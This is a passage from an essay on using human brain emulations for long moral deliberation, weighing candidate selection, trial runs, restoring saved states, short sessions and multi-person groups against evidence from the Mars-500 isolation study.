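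Those writers are concerned with the labour market. An organiser who ignored productivity when choosing deliberators could still narrow the range of values by selecting people who would be content. People who are happy alone for years may care less than most about family, touch, novelty or the outdoors. Because they never missed such things, they may leave them out when deciding what a good future contains.

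Mars-500 gives this worry less support than one might expect. The two men who coped best, c and d, were also the two whom crewmates named most often as companions, so the men who tolerated confinement best were not obviously loners. An organiser who copied c without d might therefore remove part of what kept c well, though copying whole teams, as Hanson expects, would avoid this. But confinement seems to have made the crew care less about one another's welfare and more about independence, so a deliberator chosen for their values might end up with different ones.

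There may be no neutral way to settle whose values should count. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people can choose how much authority to give various processes and the attitudes of various hypothetical beings. On this view, choosing the candidates is itself a moral decision, which the organisers would make before the deliberation begins.

### Trial runs

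Emulation would also offer remedies that no space agency has. Finding a modest predictor of who copes would take about 17 crews of six. Running those crews one after another would take 24 years with humans, but under nine days with emulations at 1,000 times human speed. Organisers could also run the same person several times with different colleagues and different work, the comparison Mars-500 most lacked. If f slept badly in every group and every room, they could be fairly sure that the cause was f and not the surroundings.

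But a trial can only show what happens before it ends. Crew member e's symptoms roughly doubled after day 260, and nobody knows what happens to a healthy mind after 200 years. Running a trial for as long as the real deliberation would mean carrying out the deliberation itself. Small early differences might also make two runs of the same person turn out differently, so a good trial would not guarantee a good second run.

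Trials also raise a moral problem. If emulations can suffer, trials to find out who breaks down would make some of them suffer, and the original person's consent does not clearly cover every copy. Trials also would not help with the purely hypothetical form of Christiano's proposal until somebody could run the emulation, because nobody could observe the deliberator before then.

### Restarting from a saved state

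When a run goes wrong, organisers could return the emulation to an earlier state. Hanson thinks it would be practical to save a copy every five subjective minutes, so they would need to lose very little. Restoring a saved copy is probably the best way to deal with both exhaustion and sudden breakdown.

Restarting the run works less well for slow changes, because someone has to decide when the person went wrong. Suppose that after 80 years an emulation rejects a moral belief that everyone outside holds. This might be the insight the organisers were hoping for, or a sign that isolation has warped the person's judgement. If the organisers restart the run every time they dislike the conclusion, they will eventually get one that matches their own opinions. They could commit in advance to restart only on evidence such as poor sleep, incoherence or failure on simple tests, but a person can drift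 a long way without showing any of these.

A saved state also preserves any faults it contains. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could keep stored values intact for millions or even billions of years. That would protect against drift, but if the original choice was a mistake, every restart would repeat it.

### Short sessions

Another approach is to keep each session so short that isolation hardly begins. A fresh copy might work for an hour or a day, write down what it had found and stop. Most of the trouble in Mars-500 took longer than that to develop. Crew member b's bedtime took about two weeks to move past 4:00, and e's mood worsened over months. Only f's lapses were clear from the first quarter, and organisers could start each copy of f from a rested state.

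Long thought is harder to divide than office work, however, because each new copy has to read what earlier ones wrote. If every eight-hour session adds one page and a copy reads 30 pages an hour, after 240 sessions a new copy would spend its whole session reading. Summaries would postpone this, but whoever writes them decides what later copies will consider, and a small bias could grow from one summary to the next. Some ideas may also require a mind that has changed over years of work, and each reset would undo those changes.

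How the copies feel about being stopped also matters. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers on whether a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A little over a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Since people disagree about this, choosing only those who accept deletion would add another filter on values. An alternative is to let the person rest among friends between sessions and keep their memories. This is kinder and lets them learn, but it brings back the long confinement.

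### Several different people

Emulating several people is the most direct way to guard against copying one person's weakness, and it also widens the range of values. It would do little good if they had all passed the same selection process, since ten agreeable, cheerful early risers might share the same blind spots. Organisers would need to include some candidates whom a space agency would reject, perhaps someone as frank about low mood as crew member e, and give them support that a crew travelling to Mars could not have.

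How the group is arranged matters as much as who is in it. Men who had to live together in Moscow became increasingly reluctant to express negative feelings to one another, and a group that expects to spend centuries together has even more reason to avoid conflict. This reluctance would be a serious problem for deliberators, whose work consists largely of telling one another that they are wrong. They could work separately before comparing conclusions, with fresh copies to argue each side, though each would then spend more time alone.

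If they still disagreed, the organisers would have to take a vote, look for a compromise or trust one person above the rest. The deliberators could debate which of these to use, but they would need some rule for ending that debate.
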